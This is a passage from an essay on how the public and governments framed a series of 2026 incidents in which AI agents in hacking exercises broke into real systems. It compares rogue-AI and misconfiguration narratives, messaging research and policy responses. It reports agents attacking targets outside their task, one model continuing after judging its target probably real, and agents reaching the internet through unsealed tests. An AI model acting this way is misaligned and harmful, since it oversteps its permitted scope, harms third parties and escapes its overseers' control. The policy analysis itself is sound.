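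The experiments also measured individuals, while much of the complaint concerns institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A person can worry about two risks at once more easily than a parliamentary committee can investigate both. Suppose a committee holds ten hearings on AI a year, all on present harms. If it then gives six of them to escaped agents, four remain for present harms. If public alarm instead leads it to hold 20 hearings, present harms could get 14 even with six on escaped agents. Comparing the agendas of legislatures and research funders before and after September 2026 would show which of these happened.

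### What a simple story can do

Most people can't judge whether a test environment is secure, but they can vote and complain. A recent British scandal shows how much a simple story can help them do so. From 1999, faulty accounting software called Horizon showed money missing from local post offices, and courts convicted more than 900 people who ran them. A public inquiry had been hearing evidence for nearly two years when, in January 2024, the broadcaster ITV showed a four-part drama about the victims. Within ten days the prime minister promised a law to clear them, and Parliament passed it that May. The drama left out most of the software engineering and blamed the Post Office and its managers, although it could easily have blamed only the software.

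Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when few voters care about an issue, lobbyists and officials decide it, so anyone who wants AI regulated has to make voters care. They cite films that did this for other causes, such as *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war. But they think extinction is the wrong subject for such a story, because people avoid reminders of death and have no experience of anything like an AI takeover.

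In their test on 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Jobs came first and children second. Weapons of mass destruction scored modestly, inequality and mental health scored lower, and existential risk came last. The paper's summary ranks existential risk last in every demographic group, but the detailed results rank it fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

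The forced-choice test ranked messages but couldn't show whether any of them would get people to act, and nobody had to sign a petition or call a politician. Several of the researchers work for organisations that campaign on AI or advise campaigners. The test also took place nine months before the Hugging Face attack, when there were no recent events to pair with a warning of extinction. In September 2026 such a warning reached more people than any previous AI campaign had. That attention didn't necessarily create political pressure, and voters still ranked AI 22nd of 39 issues.

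The proposed alternative also has a problem with the fourth check. Trippenbach and colleagues take the risk of extinction seriously, and hope that campaigns about jobs and children will create demand for rules that also reduce the larger risks. A father who joins such a campaign because he worries about his daughter's chatbot might help pass a law that governs how the most powerful models are trained but does nothing for her. A campaigner could avoid this by asking for measures that serve both purposes, such as independent testing before release.

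An arts and humanities scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that books about superintelligence contain "wonderful stories" that make the subject easy to talk about, but that the greatest risk may lie elsewhere. If so, the public could demand action on the wrong danger.

### What governments did

The causes of the break-ins are fairly well established. Companies gave agents hacking exercises without making sure the agents could reach only practice targets, some agents attacked real systems, and in several cases nobody noticed for months. A policy justified by the incidents should address at least one of these problems.

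| Measure | Did the incidents prompt it? | Would it deal with their causes? |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord, 29 September | Probably in part | Possibly, if companies keep their promises |
| State laws in California and New York | No; both states passed them in 2025 | Slightly |
| Federal Trade Commission investigation | Not at first, according to Axios | Possibly |
| Sanders and Casar's bill to ban superintelligence | Unclear | Not directly |
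| Local and national halts to data centre construction | No | No |

Donald Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the accord. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump had dismissed the need for guardrails two weeks earlier, so the public alarm probably had some effect on him. An auditor might well have noticed that a hacking exercise had an open internet connection. But the accord is voluntary, and an auditor who looked only at a company's own systems would miss a fault at a contractor such as Irregular.

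The state laws require developers to report serious safety incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York, where the law takes effect in January 2027. It isn't clear that break-ins like those of 2026 would qualify. Even if they did, the reporting deadline starts only when a company learns of an incident. Anthropic published its first three cases six days after identifying them, but more than three months after the earliest one occurred. A duty to monitor tests and search old records would have saved far more time than a duty to report quickly.

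The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that treat customers unfairly or deceive them, for instance about a product's safety. Its investigation therefore concerns what companies did and said, which is what critics of the rogue machine story want people to focus on.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill in early September, when several break-ins were already public. A pause in advanced development would stop companies from training more capable agents, but it wouldn't secure a badly built test, and the models that broke into other companies already exist. The bill makes most sense as a response to the takeover at the end of the story. People who think a takeover is likely will see the bill as addressing the main danger, while others will think it misses the actual faults.

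Data centres are a separate matter. Luccioni and LaCroix list San Francisco, Hamilton in Canada, New York State and Thailand among the places that have temporarily halted construction because of worries about power, water and land. A halt may be a good answer to those worries, but someone who sees everything about AI as one story might also mistake it for a victory over rogue agents.

Luccioni and LaCroix go further and argue that policies meant to govern "AI" must fail because the word doesn't refer to one class of technologies. That seems too strong, since food safety laws set different rules for oysters and flour. But their example, President Biden's 2023 order, is a useful warning. The order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. That threshold measures how much computing went into a model but doesn't show whether its tests are sealed.

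### The story of the isolated mistake

People who find the catastrophe story exaggerated often prefer another one, which runs roughly like this:

> A contractor left an internet connection open during a test. The AI followed its instructions and reached the wrong target. Engineers have corrected the setting, and no customers were harmed.

This account is also a story, with a cause, a character who made a mistake, and an ending in which order returns. It sounds more factual than talk of rogue machines, so readers may forget to check it.

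The parts of the shared story are largely accurate for the tests that Irregular ran. But the story leaves out that one of Anthropic's models carried on after concluding that its target was probably real. It also can't explain the British test or the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents got online by other means. Still, in all of these incidents, agents pursued an assigned task by attacking people or systems outside it, and treating the incidents as unrelated accidents overlooks this.

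The word "misconfiguration" can hide responsibility as effectively as "rogue AI" does. A sentence such as "there was a misconfiguration" leaves out who set up the test, who approved it and who failed to watch it. It also suggests a small remedy, in which engineers correct one setting and nobody asks why four large companies relied on the same contractor without checking its work.

The Horizon scandal shows how long such a story can last. The Post Office told many of the people it accused that nobody else was having trouble with the software. Each case then looked like one person's theft or incompetence, and the accused had no easy way to find one another. In 2009 the magazine *Computer Weekly* published seven of their cases together. Joining the incidents into one story corrected a distortion, because it made a fault in the software much easier to suspect. Ten years later the High Court confirmed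 that Horizon had contained bugs capable of causing false shortfalls.

Companies that disclose incidents one at a time, or only when a journalist asks, make a pattern harder to see, even if they don't intend to. According to Futrelle, by mid-September security researchers had reported more than two dozen sites hit in raids that OpenAI hadn't acknowledged. Some of those reports may be wrong, but readers who relied only on OpenAI's announcements would have counted far fewer sites.

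Sometimes the incidents really are isolated. The outages of November 2026 seem to have been isolated, since the companies and the aviation regulator each gave a separate technical cause. Anthropic's search of its old transcripts also somewhat supports the view that its break-ins came from one faulty set of tests.

A story doesn't have to be complicated to avoid both distortions. The following version is about as short as the one about the contractor:

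> In 2026 several AI companies had their agents practise hacking without making sure the agents could reach only practice targets. Some of the agents broke into real systems, and in several cases nobody noticed for months. Unless companies test more carefully, more capable agents could do much more damage.

It names the people responsible, links only events with something in common, and implies a remedy that a voter without technical knowledge could ask for. But it has no villain, no date for a catastrophe and no ending, so it might never have reached the audience that Coxon's thread did.
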